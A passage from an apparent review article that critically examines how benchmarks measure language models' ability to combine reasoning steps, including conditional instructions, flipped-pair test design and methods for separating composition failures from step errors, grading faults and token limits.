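The answer to the first problem is of no mathematical use in the second, so a gain of 21 points is surprising. It may well come from the wording of the prompts. The prompt without context contains only the problem and the word "Answer", while the prompt with the first answer also includes a statement that the second problem is a different one and an instruction to think step by step. The researchers also left out the formatting that normally marks a user's message to these models, which may have made such instructions more important. As Liu and colleagues say, the scores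 compare whole prompts and don't isolate the effect of the first answer. A test of that effect would have to keep the instructions the same and change only the answer, for example by replacing it with a wrong one.

The scores for the last two prompts differ by 1.1 points, or 11 pairs in 1,000. Without the results for individual pairs, it isn't possible to tell whether the extra reasoning helped slightly or not at all.

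Another comparison fits the view that the first answer matters little. The program can choose which answers to keep by checking them against the correct answer or by taking the most common one. Across eight models, switching methods changed success on the second problem by at most 1.6 points. We would expect such a small difference if the problems were independent, but it would also occur if the two methods usually kept the same answers.

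R1-Qwen-7B solved the second problem in 61.6% of pairs under the two-stage procedure, which presents the problems one at a time. When it got both problems in one prompt, it solved both in 15.2% of pairs, even with eight attempts. This gap doesn't by itself show that models do much better with one problem at a time, because the 15.2% figure requires two correct answers and the 61.6% figure requires one. The token limits also differ, since a model has 10,240 tokens for both answers in the single prompt and 10,240 for each answer in the two-stage procedure.

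The 15.2% is also hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' finding that 84% of R1-Qwen-7B's answers were right when a prompt contained three MATH500 problems. If the model did equally well on pairs, it would solve both problems at least 67% of the time in a single attempt. Pan and colleagues allowed about three times as many tokens and told the model how to mark each answer. Differences like these probably explain more of the low score than any difficulty in handling two problems together. They may also have inflated the accuracy departures that Zhang and colleagues measured on the same pairs.

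### Combining rules or guessing the combination

In 2024, Xu and colleagues compared parallel and sequential composition directly, using the two forms they call "by parts" and "by steps". They showed models ten worked examples and then a new input. In one condition, each example illustrated a single rule, and the model had to apply two rules to the new input. In the other, the examples already combined the rules. These are the scores of Llama 2 70B:

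| Composite task | Each rule alone | Combined, after single-rule examples | Combined, after composite examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| By parts: capitalise a word, add one to a number | 99% and 100% | 97% | 100% |
| By steps: capitalise two words and swap them | 100% and 100% | 37% | 100% |
| By steps: find a remainder; add two numbers plus one | 43% and 90% | 1% | 12% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that models can combine rules that apply to separate parts of the input, but struggle when a task needs several steps. They support this with a proof about a one-layer network with no non-linear operations. In that network, examples of two rules help with the composite task if the rules depend on separate features of the input, but may not if the features overlap. The proof is consistent with the pattern in the table, but it doesn't show that the same mechanism operates in a network as large as Llama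 2 70B.

The pattern also has exceptions. Llama 2 70B was nearly perfect at changing a verb to the past tense and at adding one to a number, but it scored 80% on another by-parts task that required both. An older Llama model with 30 billion parameters scored only 14% on the combined task.

The model may have scored only 37% on capitalising and swapping because the task was unclear, rather than because it can't combine the two operations. In an input such as "684 cat", the number and the word each look just like inputs in the examples. The input "( * bell * ford )" combines the symbols for both rules in a way the model has not seen, and nothing in the examples confirms that both apply, so "BELL FORD", which only capitalises the words, is a reasonable guess. The perfect score after composite examples shows that the model can produce the right output once the task is clear. But, as Xu and colleagues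 note, it could learn the whole pattern from those examples as one new rule instead of combining two.

Guessing can't explain the arithmetic task as easily. Composite examples raised the score only to 12%, compared with a product baseline of 39%, even though the researchers accepted the result of either order of operations as correct. The difficulty here more likely lies in carrying out several calculations.

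If ambiguity is the problem, a written explanation of the symbols should help. Xu and colleagues report that such instructions helped ChatGPT and Claude 3, though they didn't measure this on a large scale. They found limited benefit for open models. But their printed instruction for capitalising and swapping defines the asterisk as swapping, whereas in their examples it stands for capital letters. If the models received that instruction with those examples, the mismatch could have added to the ambiguity. The gap was smaller in a newer model, Llama 3 70B, which scored 72% on capitalising and swapping after single-rule examples.

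A follow-up, *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), provided better evidence. It tested 12 open models on nine composite tasks, with single-rule and composite examples in the same prompt. More composite examples raised the scores, as expected, but more single-rule examples usually lowered them. For Llama 13B, accuracy fell by 7.5 points when the number of examples of each rule rose from 2 to 30.

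The wrong answers help explain why. In one task, models had to replace two words with their opposites and then swap them. They often did only one step, and the more examples of the first rule they saw, the more often they applied only that rule. They seemed to treat the new input as another instance of whichever kind of example was most common. They also relied heavily on the symbols. When the researchers used an unrelated symbol in the composite examples and the new input, extra single-rule examples had almost no effect.

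This is a failure to recognise the task. Lack of information doesn't fully explain it, because most of these prompts included composite examples that showed the intended combination. Writing out the intermediate result in those examples didn't reliably solve the problem. Given "Grow Respect", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect" as the first step. It then only had to swap the words, but it also replaced them with their opposites again and answered "Respect Grow".

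The researchers got better results by labelling the steps. They presented each single-rule example as a composite with missing parts. For instance, an example of taking opposites had "Dry Lie" as step 1, "Wet Stand" as step 2 and question marks as step 3. With 30 examples of each rule and two composite examples, the average accuracy of the 12 models was 64% with ordinary examples, 67% with intermediate results written out and 73% with labelled steps. The labels only show where each rule belongs, not how to find an opposite or swap two words, so the extra 6 or 7 points suggest that some of the earlier errors came from misreading how the rules were combined.

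The remaining errors could have several causes, including mistakes on the individual rules. Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with labelled steps than with ordinary examples. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the newest models in the test, already scored 92% with intermediate results alone.

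## Conditional composition

A chained task specifies its steps from the start, but in a conditional task the model must first determine which step comes next, so it can do every calculation correctly and still follow the wrong branch.

### Four parts that can fail

The earlier example was "If the number of vowels in 'banana' is odd, double 5; otherwise add 7 to 5." To reach the right answer, 10, a model has to evaluate the condition, choose the matching branch, do that branch's task and ignore the other.

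| Part | Example of a failure | Wrong answer | Test that isolates the part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the condition | counts four vowels and decides the number is even | 12 | "Is the number of vowels in 'banana' odd?" |
| Choose the branch | knows the number is odd but adds 7 to 5 anyway | 12 | "The number is odd. If it is odd, reply A; otherwise reply B." |
| Do the branch task | doubles 5 incorrectly | 11 | "Double 5." |
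| Ignore the other branch | doubles 5, then also adds 7 | 17 | the same question with and without the "otherwise" clause |

The first two failures both produce 12, so the final answer doesn't show which one occurred. If the model answers "odd" when asked about the condition alone and still answers 12, the error is more likely in its choice of branch.

A designer can also simplify some parts of a composite task. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) includes a short program that returns 7 if a number is at least 42 and 3 otherwise, and the model has to give the result for 55. Each branch contains only a number, so a wrong answer must come from the comparison or the choice of branch.

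Even small models can follow one simple rule. Thavarasa and Sukumar (*Test, then Route*, 2026) gave three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters the rule "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", eight worked examples and a new number. The models were right 96% to 100% of the time in English and at least 93% of the time in five other languages. The examples probably helped, because a model could work out the rule from them. The researchers chose an easy task so that they could study how models represent a condition internally.

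### Instructions with branches

Researchers have less evidence about conditional composition than about chains. Many of the benchmarks test instruction following, and much of the score depends on features such as the reply's length or format, which require little reasoning. The benchmarks also rarely test the condition and the branch tasks separately, so researchers can't compute the kind of compositionality gap they have measured for pairs of maths questions.

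An early example is ComplexBench, which Wen, Ke and colleagues introduced in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, published in July 2024. Its 1,150 instructions combine requirements in several ways. An And instruction sets several requirements at once, for example that a summary use bullet points and have at most 100 words. A Chain instruction sets several tasks to be done in order. A Selection instruction makes the task depend on a condition, for example that the model describe a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese if it doesn't. Some instructions nest these forms, for instance by putting a second condition inside a branch of the first.

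The benchmark has 5,306 yes-or-no scoring questions. GPT-4 answers most of them, and programs check things like word counts. In a Selection, all questions about the branch count as "no" if the model doesn't choose the right one. In a Chain, all questions about a later task count as "no" if the model fails the task before it. The score is the share of questions answered "yes".

| Type | Nesting depth | Instructions | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
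|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| And | 1 | 475 | 88% | 89% | 86% | 85% |
| Chain | 1 | 70 | 79% | 78% | 77% | 69% |
| Chain | 2 | 170 | 76% | 78% | 72% | 63% |
| Selection | 1 | 80 | 82% | 76% | 75% | 66% |
| Selection | 2 | 224 | 77% | 75% | 70% | 56% |
| Selection | 3 or more | 46 | 69% | 59% | 68% | 48% |
| Selection and Chain | 2 | 30 | 80% | 70% | 57% | 57% |
| Selection and Chain | 3 or more | 55 | 63% | 58% | 57% | 48% |

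All four models did worse on Selection than on And, and worse still when the conditions were nested. The conditions may not be the only reason. A reply that follows the wrong branch gets no credit for respecting a word limit, whereas a reply to an And instruction gets that credit even if it fails another part. Selection instructions are also much longer, with the deepest ones averaging 1,410 characters, compared with 279 for And.

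The effect of nesting is also uncertain. GPT-3.5 scored 68% on instructions with only one Selection, 38% on those with only two, and 52% on those with two Selections and an And. An extra set of requirements shouldn't make a task easier, so these groups must differ in other ways.

Wen and colleagues suspect that models find it hard to carry out the right branch without interference from the others. If so, it might help to have the model choose a branch in one turn and carry it out in the next. They tried this with GPT-3.5, and its score on Selection fell by 3 points at depth 1 and by 6 points at depth 3 or more. They think errors accumulated over the turns. Interference could still be part of the problem, since the model had to read all the branches to choose one.

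*EIFBENCH* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, June 2025) presents 1,000 prompts that each contain 6 to 12 tasks and an average of 74 constraints. The tasks can be parallel, serial, conditional or nested. On the 450 prompts based on two-person dialogues, DeepSeek-R1 satisfied 79% of the constraints but met all of a task's constraints only 35% of the time. It completed two of the 450 prompts (0.44%) without a mistake. Gemini 1.5 Pro did equally well, and no other model did better.

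These figures show little about conditional composition. Zou and colleagues report scores by type of text and by the number of tasks and constraints, but not by how the tasks are joined. They describe the tasks as mostly independent and name conditional execution as something to improve. Their published example is a chain in which the model must explain an idiom, use it in a sentence and analyse that sentence.

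### The same rules in different words

A model may fail a conditional task because the wording is hard to follow. To test this, a designer can write the same rules in several ways. Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *TOD-ProcBench*, did so with 55 customer-service procedures, which have up to four levels of conditions. A shortened example shows the three formats:

```
Nested       If the customer asks about returns:
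                 If silver member: allow 6 months
                 If bronze member: allow 90 days

Flattened    If the customer asks about returns AND is a silver member:
                 allow 6 months
             If the customer asks about returns AND is a bronze member:
                 allow 90 days

Structured   {"conditions": ["asks about returns", "silver member"],
              "actions": ["allow 6 months"]}
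```

In one task, the model reads an unfinished conversation, finds the procedure that applies and picks the agent's next action from a list of 30. In another, it decides whether an agent's reply follows the procedure. Half the replies follow it, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Task | Nested | Flattened | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | find procedure and next action | 39% | 39% | 39% |
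| Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2 | find procedure and next action | 33% | 21% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | find procedure and next action | 31% | 28% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | check a reply | 76% | 75% | 75% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2 | check a reply | 72% | 71% | 72% |
| Qwen3-14B | check a reply | 70% | 70% | 69% |

Flattening the rules, which removes the need to keep track of levels, made little difference to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and lowered the other two models' scores on the first task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet V2's score seems to have dropped because it found the right procedure less often, 47% of the time in the flattened format compared with 73% in the nested format. When the researchers let it name two candidates, its overall score was 39% in both formats, so its ability to follow the conditions may not have changed at all.

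The models checked replies about equally well in every format, so the wording doesn't explain their mistakes on this task. To create bad replies, the researchers changed a number in the procedure, replaced an action, or used an action from another branch, such as applying the standard return terms to a gold member. The published accuracy combines all three, so it doesn't show how often models notice that an agent has followed the wrong branch.

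In a third task, models wrote the agent's next reply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's replies followed the procedure at least 95% of the time in all three formats, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the judge, and it had been only about 76% accurate at checking replies.

### Conditions that depend on one another

In the "banana" example, the model can evaluate the condition before processing the branches, but that isn't always possible. Suppose a traveller will pay more than $500 only for first class, and will fly first class only without a layover. Whether a price is acceptable then depends on the class, which in turn is acceptable or not depending on the layovers.

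Kohli, Kumar and Sun (2024) built the benchmark *GroundCocoa* from such requests. A program picks two to six features of a flight, randomly chooses which combinations to accept, and condenses them into either-or rules that must all hold. The first rule above, for example, becomes "the flight costs at most $500 or is in first class". GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the rules as natural requests, and people checked them. The model must pick the only one of five real flights that fits the request.

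The 4,849 questions contain only 728 different requests, because many requests appear with several sets of flights. Guessing would score 20%. GPT-4 Turbo did best, scoring 62% when it answered directly and 67% when it reasoned step by step after a worked example. Llama 3.1 70B improved from 58% to 60% with the same method, while Gemini Pro fell from 42% to 34%.

This is closer to a reasoning test than most of the instruction benchmarks, but a model can still fail by comparing two travel times incorrectly. It may also rely on what travellers usually want. GPT-4 Turbo scored 65% on ordinary requests and 59% on those with an unusual wish, such as a minimum number of layovers, although the logic is no harder. The gap shrank to 2 points with step-by-step reasoning, perhaps because the worked example also contained unusual wishes.

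Kohli and colleagues also looked at the share of a request's conditions that the correct flight satisfied. GPT-4 Turbo made more mistakes when this share was close to half. A model that only counted matches would show the same pattern, because a correct flight with many matches stands out. But identifying those flights also tends to take less logical work, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo was counting.

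### Conditions in videos

The most detailed recent results on branches are in *Video-IFBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026), a benchmark with about 1,500 instructions for more than 700 videos. In a Selection instruction, the right branch depends on what happens in the video. In a Nested instruction, the conditions form a tree with only one correct path. A language model creates false conditions by altering true facts, for instance by changing "pours water" to "does not pour water".

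The table gives the average share of constraints that each model satisfied. A reply that fails to do the required task, for example because it follows the wrong branch, gets zero.

| Model | One task | Several tasks | Selection | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 89% | 69% | 54% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, with reasoning | 79% | 86% | 52% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, without reasoning | 70% | 83% | 24% | 12% |
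| GPT-5.4 | 73% | 82% | 21% | 12% |

The models handled several tasks in one prompt well, so the low scores on conditional instructions don't come from the number of tasks alone. Part of the difficulty is visual, because a model that misses the detail in a condition will choose the wrong branch however well it reasons. GPT-5.4 may have been at a disadvantage because it received 50 frames from each video, whereas Gemini 3 Pro received one per second, up to 600 for the longest videos. The two Qwen versions allow a fairer comparison. Between them, reasoning added 9 points on single tasks and 28 on Selection, which suggests that it helps particularly with conditions.

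Liu and colleagues then varied the number of branches while keeping the correct one the same. With two, three and four branches, Qwen3.5-397B without reasoning did the right task 58%, 51% and 39% of the time. They conclude that models become less reliable when they have more conditions to compare, but adding branches also makes a lucky guess less likely. If the model guesses evenly among the branches whenever it can't identify the right one, it identified the right one in about 16%, 26% and 19% of cases, which is not a steady decline.

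The position of the correct branch had a clearer effect. When the researchers moved the same branch from first to second to third place, the model's success rate fell from 71% to 35% to 29% without reasoning, and from 76% to 59% to 53% with it. Judging by the percentages, the sample was probably only about 50 instructions, but the drop without reasoning is too large to be chance. Gemma 4 31B did not favor the first branch, with success rates of 33%, 43% and 39%.

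### Balanced branches and flipped pairs

A preference for the first branch can inflate a score if the first branch is usually correct, which can easily happen by accident. In ComplexBench's two-branch instructions, the annotators made the first branch correct about 70% of the time. Wen and colleagues noticed this and added versions with different conditions so that each position was correct equally often.

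A model's score can depend on how often each of the three positions is correct. The version of Qwen without reasoning scores 45% if all three are correct equally often, and 59% if the first is correct 70% of the time and the others 15% each.

Balancing the branches removes this advantage, but a model that ignores the condition can still get many single questions right. A stricter test uses flipped pairs, two versions of a question that differ in one fact, which changes the correct branch. For example, replacing "banana" with "lemon", which has two vowels, changes the right answer from 10 to 12. The model gets credit only if it answers both versions correctly.

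In the earlier example of an unbalanced benchmark, where one branch is correct for 80% of the questions, a model that always takes that branch scores 65%. It does either branch task correctly 80% of the time, and when it takes the wrong branch, its answer still matches the correct one by coincidence 5% of the time. On flipped pairs, the same model scores 4% (0.8 × 0.05).

The pair score assumes that the two attempts are independent. A model that gives the same answer both times scores zero, because the two versions have different right answers. The designer should therefore make sure that the branches never lead to the same result.

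The same assumptions give these scores for other models:

| How the model chooses a branch | Single questions | Flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the more common branch | 65% | 4% |
| Guesses evenly | 42.5% | 18% |
| Evaluates the condition correctly 90% of the time | 72.5% | 53% |
| Always evaluates the condition correctly | 80% | 64% |

On single questions, a model that ignores the condition scores within 8 points of one that usually evaluates it correctly, but on flipped pairs the gap is 49 points. A model that ignores the condition has an expected score of at most 18% on pairs, whatever mix of branches it chooses, so a score well above that is evidence that a model uses the condition.

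Pair scores need their own baseline because even a model that always chooses correctly scores lower on pairs than on single instructions. Wen and colleagues scored instructions jointly in groups, and GPT-4 got everything right in only 14.9% of groups with nested conditions. For comparison, a model that follows each version perfectly half the time would succeed on 12.5% of groups of three. On instructions with a single level of conditions, joint scoring lowered the results of stronger models less than those of weaker ones.

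The changed fact should affect only the condition. In one ComplexBench group, the painting changes from the Mona Lisa to a galloping horse. This changes the language of the description but also gives the model a different painting to describe, which may be harder or easier. In the "banana" example, neither branch task uses the word, so only the condition changes.

A designer can learn more by also swapping the branches, as Thavarasa and Sukumar did with "dog" and "cat". This gives four versions of each question:

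| Word | Rule | Right answer | Model that always takes the first branch | Model that always doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| banana | if odd, double 5; otherwise add 7 to 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| lemon | if odd, double 5; otherwise add 7 to 5 | 12 | 10 (wrong) | 10 (wrong) |
| banana | if odd, add 7 to 5; otherwise double 5 | 12 | 12 | 10 (wrong) |
| lemon | if odd, add 7 to 5; otherwise double 5 | 10 | 12 (wrong) | 10 |

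Both models get half the versions right, but different ones. The first is biased toward a position and the second toward a task. This difference could not have been detected with the original pair of questions.

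## Telling a failure to combine steps from other causes of a low score

Suppose a researcher asks a model to double the number of vowels in "banana" and write the result in Roman numerals. The right answer is VI, and the model gets no credit. Separate tests showed that it can count vowels and double numbers, so perhaps it failed to combine the two steps. But there are other possible explanations:

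- The model counts vowels correctly only some of the time.
- The extra text in the longer question distracted it.
- It didn't work out which steps to do, or in what order.
- It can't write Roman numerals, which neither of the separate tests covered.
- It reached its token limit before it gave an answer.
- It answered "VI", but the grader was looking for "6".

Any of these can lower the composite score of a model that has no trouble combining steps.

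### Why one correct answer isn't enough

Testing each part once and keeping only the composites whose parts the model got right does not rule out errors on the parts. A model that solves each of two parts 80% of the time will still fail 36% of those composites, even if it combines the parts perfectly.

The share of failed composites whose parts the model solved separately is also misleading. For this model the share is 64%, because its results on the separate tests are independent of its result on the composite. For a model that solves each part 95% of the time, the share is 90%. The better model's failures therefore look more like failures to combine steps, although neither model has trouble combining them.

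A simple remedy is to select the composites using one set of attempts at the parts, then measure the parts again with fresh attempts. The second time, the 80% model will solve both parts for only 64% of the selected composites, which matches its composite score. If the composite score is clearly below the second measurement, unreliable primitives can't fully explain the low score.

Many researchers make a model always choose its most likely next token, so that it gives almost the same answer every time. Even then, one correct answer on a separate test of a step isn't strong evidence that the model can do that step within a composite task. A model may give the right date for an event when the question is worded one way and the wrong date when it is reworded, and a composite never words a step exactly as the separate test does.

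### Checking the effect of longer text

Each question in AgentCoMa, a 2025 benchmark by Alazraki and colleagues, needs a commonsense choice followed by one arithmetic operation. One question lists a power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, a leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and asks how many items go into a cabinet for electrical items. The answer is 5. The benchmark also tests each step separately. The commonsense question leaves out the numbers and asks which items go into the cabinet. The arithmetic question names the drill, the three cords and the leaf blower, and asks how many items that makes. People wrote all the questions, and a second person solved each one to catch mistakes.

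The researchers tested 61 open models with 1.5 to 141 billion parameters, the newest from 2025. When the parts were asked separately, the median score was above 85% on each kind of question, and the median model got both parts right for nearly 75% of the composite questions. The median composite score was 42%. Unreliable answers alone shouldn't produce such a gap, because they would lower the share of questions with both parts right about as much as they would lower the composite score.

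Flawed questions don't seem to explain the low scores. Forty-five people without special training answered 82.8% of the composites correctly, and answered both parts correctly for 78.9% of them, which suggests that most of the questions are clear and have correct reference answers. These figures don't measure how well an individual combines steps, because different people answered each composite and its parts.

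Alazraki and colleagues tested whether length was the problem by putting the numbers back into the commonsense questions, which could be answered without them. The arithmetic questions were already about as long as the composites. Most models, especially the smaller ones, got fewer of the lengthened questions right, but the drop was moderate compared with that on the composites. Distraction, which also affected models on pairs of school maths questions, therefore explains only part of the gap.

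An unclear plan doesn't seem to be the main cause either. Every prompt for the composites included two worked examples showing a choice followed by a calculation. The researchers also tested 16 of the models with examples that spelled out a follow-up question for each step. The average gap was 27 points with the follow-up questions and 29 points without them.

The token limit is harder to rule out. The researchers cut replies off at 2,048 tokens, which is plenty for a short solution but far below the 32,000 that Pan and colleagues allowed reasoning models. Some reasoning models may have hit this limit more often on the composites. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the gap was about as large for models that don't write long chains of thought.

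The gap almost disappeared on two older benchmarks that combine steps of the same kind. On Bamboogle, a set of factual questions, the 16 models on average solved both parts of 53% of the questions and got 52% of the composites right. On MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, the average gap was less than 1 point. Alazraki and colleagues conclude that models have particular trouble mixing two kinds of reasoning.

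The MultiArith result is weak support for this, since the models got nearly everything right and had little room to show a gap. Bamboogle is a better comparison, but AgentCoMa's questions also make some mistakes easier. A model that overlooks the word "electrical" can count all 18 tools, whereas a question about when an unnamed person died has no such easy wrong answer. Questions with two commonsense steps and mistakes that are equally easy to make would help to separate the two explanations.

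Alazraki and colleagues suggest that models have rarely seen mixed questions in training. Their evidence is indirect. The composites scored lower than the separate questions on a measure of how predictable a text is to a model. They also examined two of the models' neurons, the small computing units inside a network. In Llama 3.1 8B, the neurons that contributed most to correct answers on the composites overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic questions and by 3% with those for the commonsense questions. In GeneralReasoner 4B, the overlaps were 54% and 10%. They infer that the models use their arithmetic neurons on the composites and leave the commonsense ones largely inactive.

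A simpler explanation for the overlap is that a composite and its arithmetic question have the same numerical answer and nearly the same text, while the answer to the commonsense question is usually a list of words. A model that combined the steps perfectly might show much the same overlap. Comparing composites that a model solved with composites that it failed would be more informative.

The evidence on stronger models is limited. In a preliminary test of models from OpenAI and Google, the best composite score was 72%. That model scored 88% on each part, so its composite score was only about 5 points below the product baseline. Another model scored 94% on one part and 98% on the other, but only 67% on the composites.

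### Testing each fact in several wordings

*Composition Collapse*, published in May 2026, tests the parts much more strictly. Its 390 questions are about the dates of historical events, such as whether the telephone or powered flight came first. The model must first answer questions about each fact correctly in several wordings, then answer each sub-question correctly on its own. The paper calls these two requirements gates and measures residual composition failures only on composites that pass both.

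Without the first gate, the models' failure rates were 2.5 to 9.8 points higher, and 15% to 44% of the composites that passed the second gate involved at least one fact that the model didn't answer consistently. Unreliable facts therefore inflate the apparent gap, but they explain only a small part of it for these models, which have 7 to 13 billion parameters.

These are the results for questions with two facts:

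| Model | Consistency on individual facts | Composites that passed | Composites failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7% | 17 | 0 (0%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.9% | 25 | 3 (12%) |
| DeepHermes-3 | 88.0% | 19 | 9 (47%) |

The three models are about equally reliable on the facts, but fail at very different rates. The samples are tiny because all these composites come from a set of 30. The true failure rate could be as high as about 20% for Qwen3-8B, and anywhere from 24% to 71% for DeepHermes-3. The difference between those two is unlikely to be chance, but the difference between three failures in 25 and none in 17 could be. Each model was also scored on a different selection of questions, the ones where it passed the gates.

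The questions in this set should be easy to combine, because the two events are always more than 50 years apart. The paper attributes the differences between models to training. Qwen3-8B was trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers, while DeepHermes-3 was trained to imitate written reasoning. But the two were also built on different base models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

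A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same two- and four-fact questions, using either reinforcement learning or imitation of written reasoning. On four-fact questions, reinforcement learning lowered the residual failure rate from 69.8% to 24.5%, while imitation raised it to 76.9%. Consistency on the individual facts changed by about 3 points at most, so better knowledge can't explain the improvement. The improvement was much smaller on eight-fact questions, where the copy trained by reinforcement learning still failed 74% of the time, compared with 81% before training.

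The researchers also checked whether the models were failing to recall facts during a longer question. They put invented facts in the prompt for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it didn't have to recall any from training. It answered all the sub-questions correctly in 36 of 165 cases, but failed most of those 36 composites. The paper reports a failure rate of 89%, although its results for the five types of question give 78% when combined.

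Much of the failure seems to come from how little the models were allowed to write. The standard prompt asked for one to four sentences of reasoning, even for questions with eight or more facts. When Qwen3-8B was free to reason at length, its failure rate fell from 57% to 29% on four-fact questions and from 92% to 23% on eight-fact questions. It corrected 23 of 32 earlier failures, so in most of these cases it could combine the facts, but not within a few sentences.

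Grading problems also lower scores. The researchers reviewed 251 failures from all the models and found that 28% were scoring or format problems in which the model's reasoning was largely correct.

Gates can also exclude composites for the wrong reason. The base version of Llama 3 8B, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, scored 0% on consistency for individual facts. The paper treats this as a lack of stable knowledge. But the facts are as familiar as the year the telephone was invented, and the prompt demanded a strict answer format, so it seems more likely that the model didn't follow the format.

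In *One Word, Different Action*, Liu, Yang and Lei (2026) apply a similar selection to robot instructions. A composite instruction might tell the robot to inspect exactly two named objects and exclude a third. The matched parts use the same scene and object list but impose one requirement at a time, so a harder scene can't explain a lower composite score. They then calculate the model's success rate on the composites whose matched parts it got right.

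| Model | All composites correct | Correct when all matched parts were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 94.9% | 81.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 82.8% | 92.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.6% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 100% |

In these results, published in September 2026, GLM-5 and Mistral 7B did worse on composites whose parts they could do, when they should have done better. This may be because the second column counts each group of four related instructions as a single case, so one mistake fails the whole group. Liu and colleagues don't report how many composites had parts that each model could do. Qwen2.5-7B's perfect score may come from very few, since the model got only 5% right when an instruction excluded one object and prohibited inspecting another.

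### Supplying the plan and the intermediate answers

Testing the parts separately doesn't show whether a model knows which parts to use. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, address this by giving a model increasing amounts of help with the same problem. Their method, OracleLadder, uses GPT-5.4 to break a competition maths problem into milestones, which are intermediate questions with their own answers. The model gets eight attempts at each milestone alone. It also gets eight attempts at the full problem under each of three conditions:

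- without help;
- with a roadmap that lists the milestones;
- with the roadmap and the correct answer to every milestone.

The researchers count one correct attempt out of eight as a success. They call it a composition gap when a model solves each milestone separately but never solves the full problem, even when given the milestone answers.

The milestone test is lenient, since a model that solves a milestone only 20% of the time has an 83% chance of passing. This leniency matters less here because the last condition supplies the milestone answers, so the model doesn't have to work them out again.

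In September 2026, Wang and colleagues published results for six models on 354 problems. The table shows four of the models. The other two, both further-trained versions of Qwen3-8B-Base, had composition gaps of 44% and 47%.

| Outcome | gpt-oss-20b | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without help | 45% | 40% | 15% | 21% |
| Passed milestones, needed the roadmap | 9% | 7% | 11% | 12% |
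| Passed milestones, also needed their answers | 4% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Composition gap | 33% | 35% | 48% | 48% |
| Failed a milestone and couldn't solve the problem without help | 8% | 16% | 20% | 12% |

Some failures come from not having a plan. Llama 3.3 70B solved 52 problems without help and 94 when given a roadmap for each one. A roadmap for a different problem didn't help (48 solved), and general advice on breaking a problem into steps helped only slightly (60 solved), so the improvement came from the roadmap's content rather than the longer prompt.

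The composition gap was the largest category of failure for every model, at 33% to 48%, but the researchers had selected problems for this pattern, so the range isn't an estimate for maths problems in general. They started with 2,000 problems, and GPT-5.4 produced a valid set of milestones for 1,024 of them. From those, they kept the problems that Qwen3-8B-Base failed in all eight attempts even though it solved every milestone at least once.

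Without that selection, the pattern was rare. Wang and colleagues also tested a later version of Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on 35 problems from MATH500 and 38 from the AIME that it had failed to solve in four attempts. It showed a composition gap on none of the MATH500 problems and one of the AIME problems. The roadmaps for these problems had about five milestones each instead of two, and the model could solve only 29% of the MATH500 milestones and 38% of the AIME ones. Most of its failures therefore counted as an inability to do one of the steps.

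Whether a model can do all the steps of a problem depends on how finely the problem is divided, so the same failure can count as a composition gap under one division but not another. A second language model wrote more detailed roadmaps for 39 of the original problems. With the original roadmaps, gpt-oss-20b showed a composition gap on 12 of them. With the detailed roadmaps, it showed one on a single problem. It still couldn't solve 11 of the 12, but it now failed at least one milestone in each.

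### What the unsolved problems contain

The milestone test leaves out the final step of each roadmap, because that step's answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. A model can therefore pass the test but lack a skill the problem requires, like the model that can't write Roman numerals.

Two of the researchers examined 100 problems that one of the further-trained models had failed at every level of help. They classified the main cause of each failure as follows:

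| Cause | Problems |
|---|---|
| The milestones omit a step needed to reach the answer | 50 |
| The reference answer is wrong, damaged or ambiguous | 26 |
| The model failed to combine sufficient milestones | 18 |
| The problem is too hard for the model | 5 |
| A milestone doesn't make sense on its own | 1 |

The two agreed on 67 of the problems and settled the rest with a rule that favoured faults in the data as the explanation. That rule should make 18 a cautious count of genuine failures to combine steps, but most of the 18 turned out not to be genuine.

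When the same model tried the 18 problems again, it solved 11, including six without any help. This isn't surprising, since a model that solves a problem 10% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row 43% of the time. Choosing the worst results from one round of attempts exaggerates the failures, just as choosing correct answers exaggerates how well a model can do the parts.

The original model later became unavailable, so the researchers gave the 18 problems to two other models, together with the roadmaps and milestone answers, and checked the replies by hand. Qwen3-8B, again with its reasoning mode off, solved 16 at least once in eight attempts, and gpt-oss-20b solved all 18. This shows that the supplied information was usually enough for a model of similar size, though not what the original model could do. Five of the problems had defective reference answers. Another had two parts,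 and Qwen3-8B answered both correctly every time, but the original grading program read only the last answer.

Of the two problems that Qwen3-8B never solved, one came with wrong milestone answers. The other is the clearest example of a failure to combine steps. Qwen3-8B solved both milestones in all eight attempts and then received both answers, but it gave the wrong area for the full problem all eight times. With the same information, gpt-oss-20b was right six times. Even here, a separate test of the final step could have shown whether Qwen3-8B was able to do it.

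Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review the problems with a composition gap to estimate the effect of grading on all six models. It flagged 22% to 29% of them as grading or format errors. Without these, the gap covers 24% to 37% of the 354 problems. Many such errors probably remain, because GPT-5.5 flagged only six of 20 problems that the human reviewers had attributed to a bad reference answer. The remaining problems also include those with missing steps, the most common cause in the human review.

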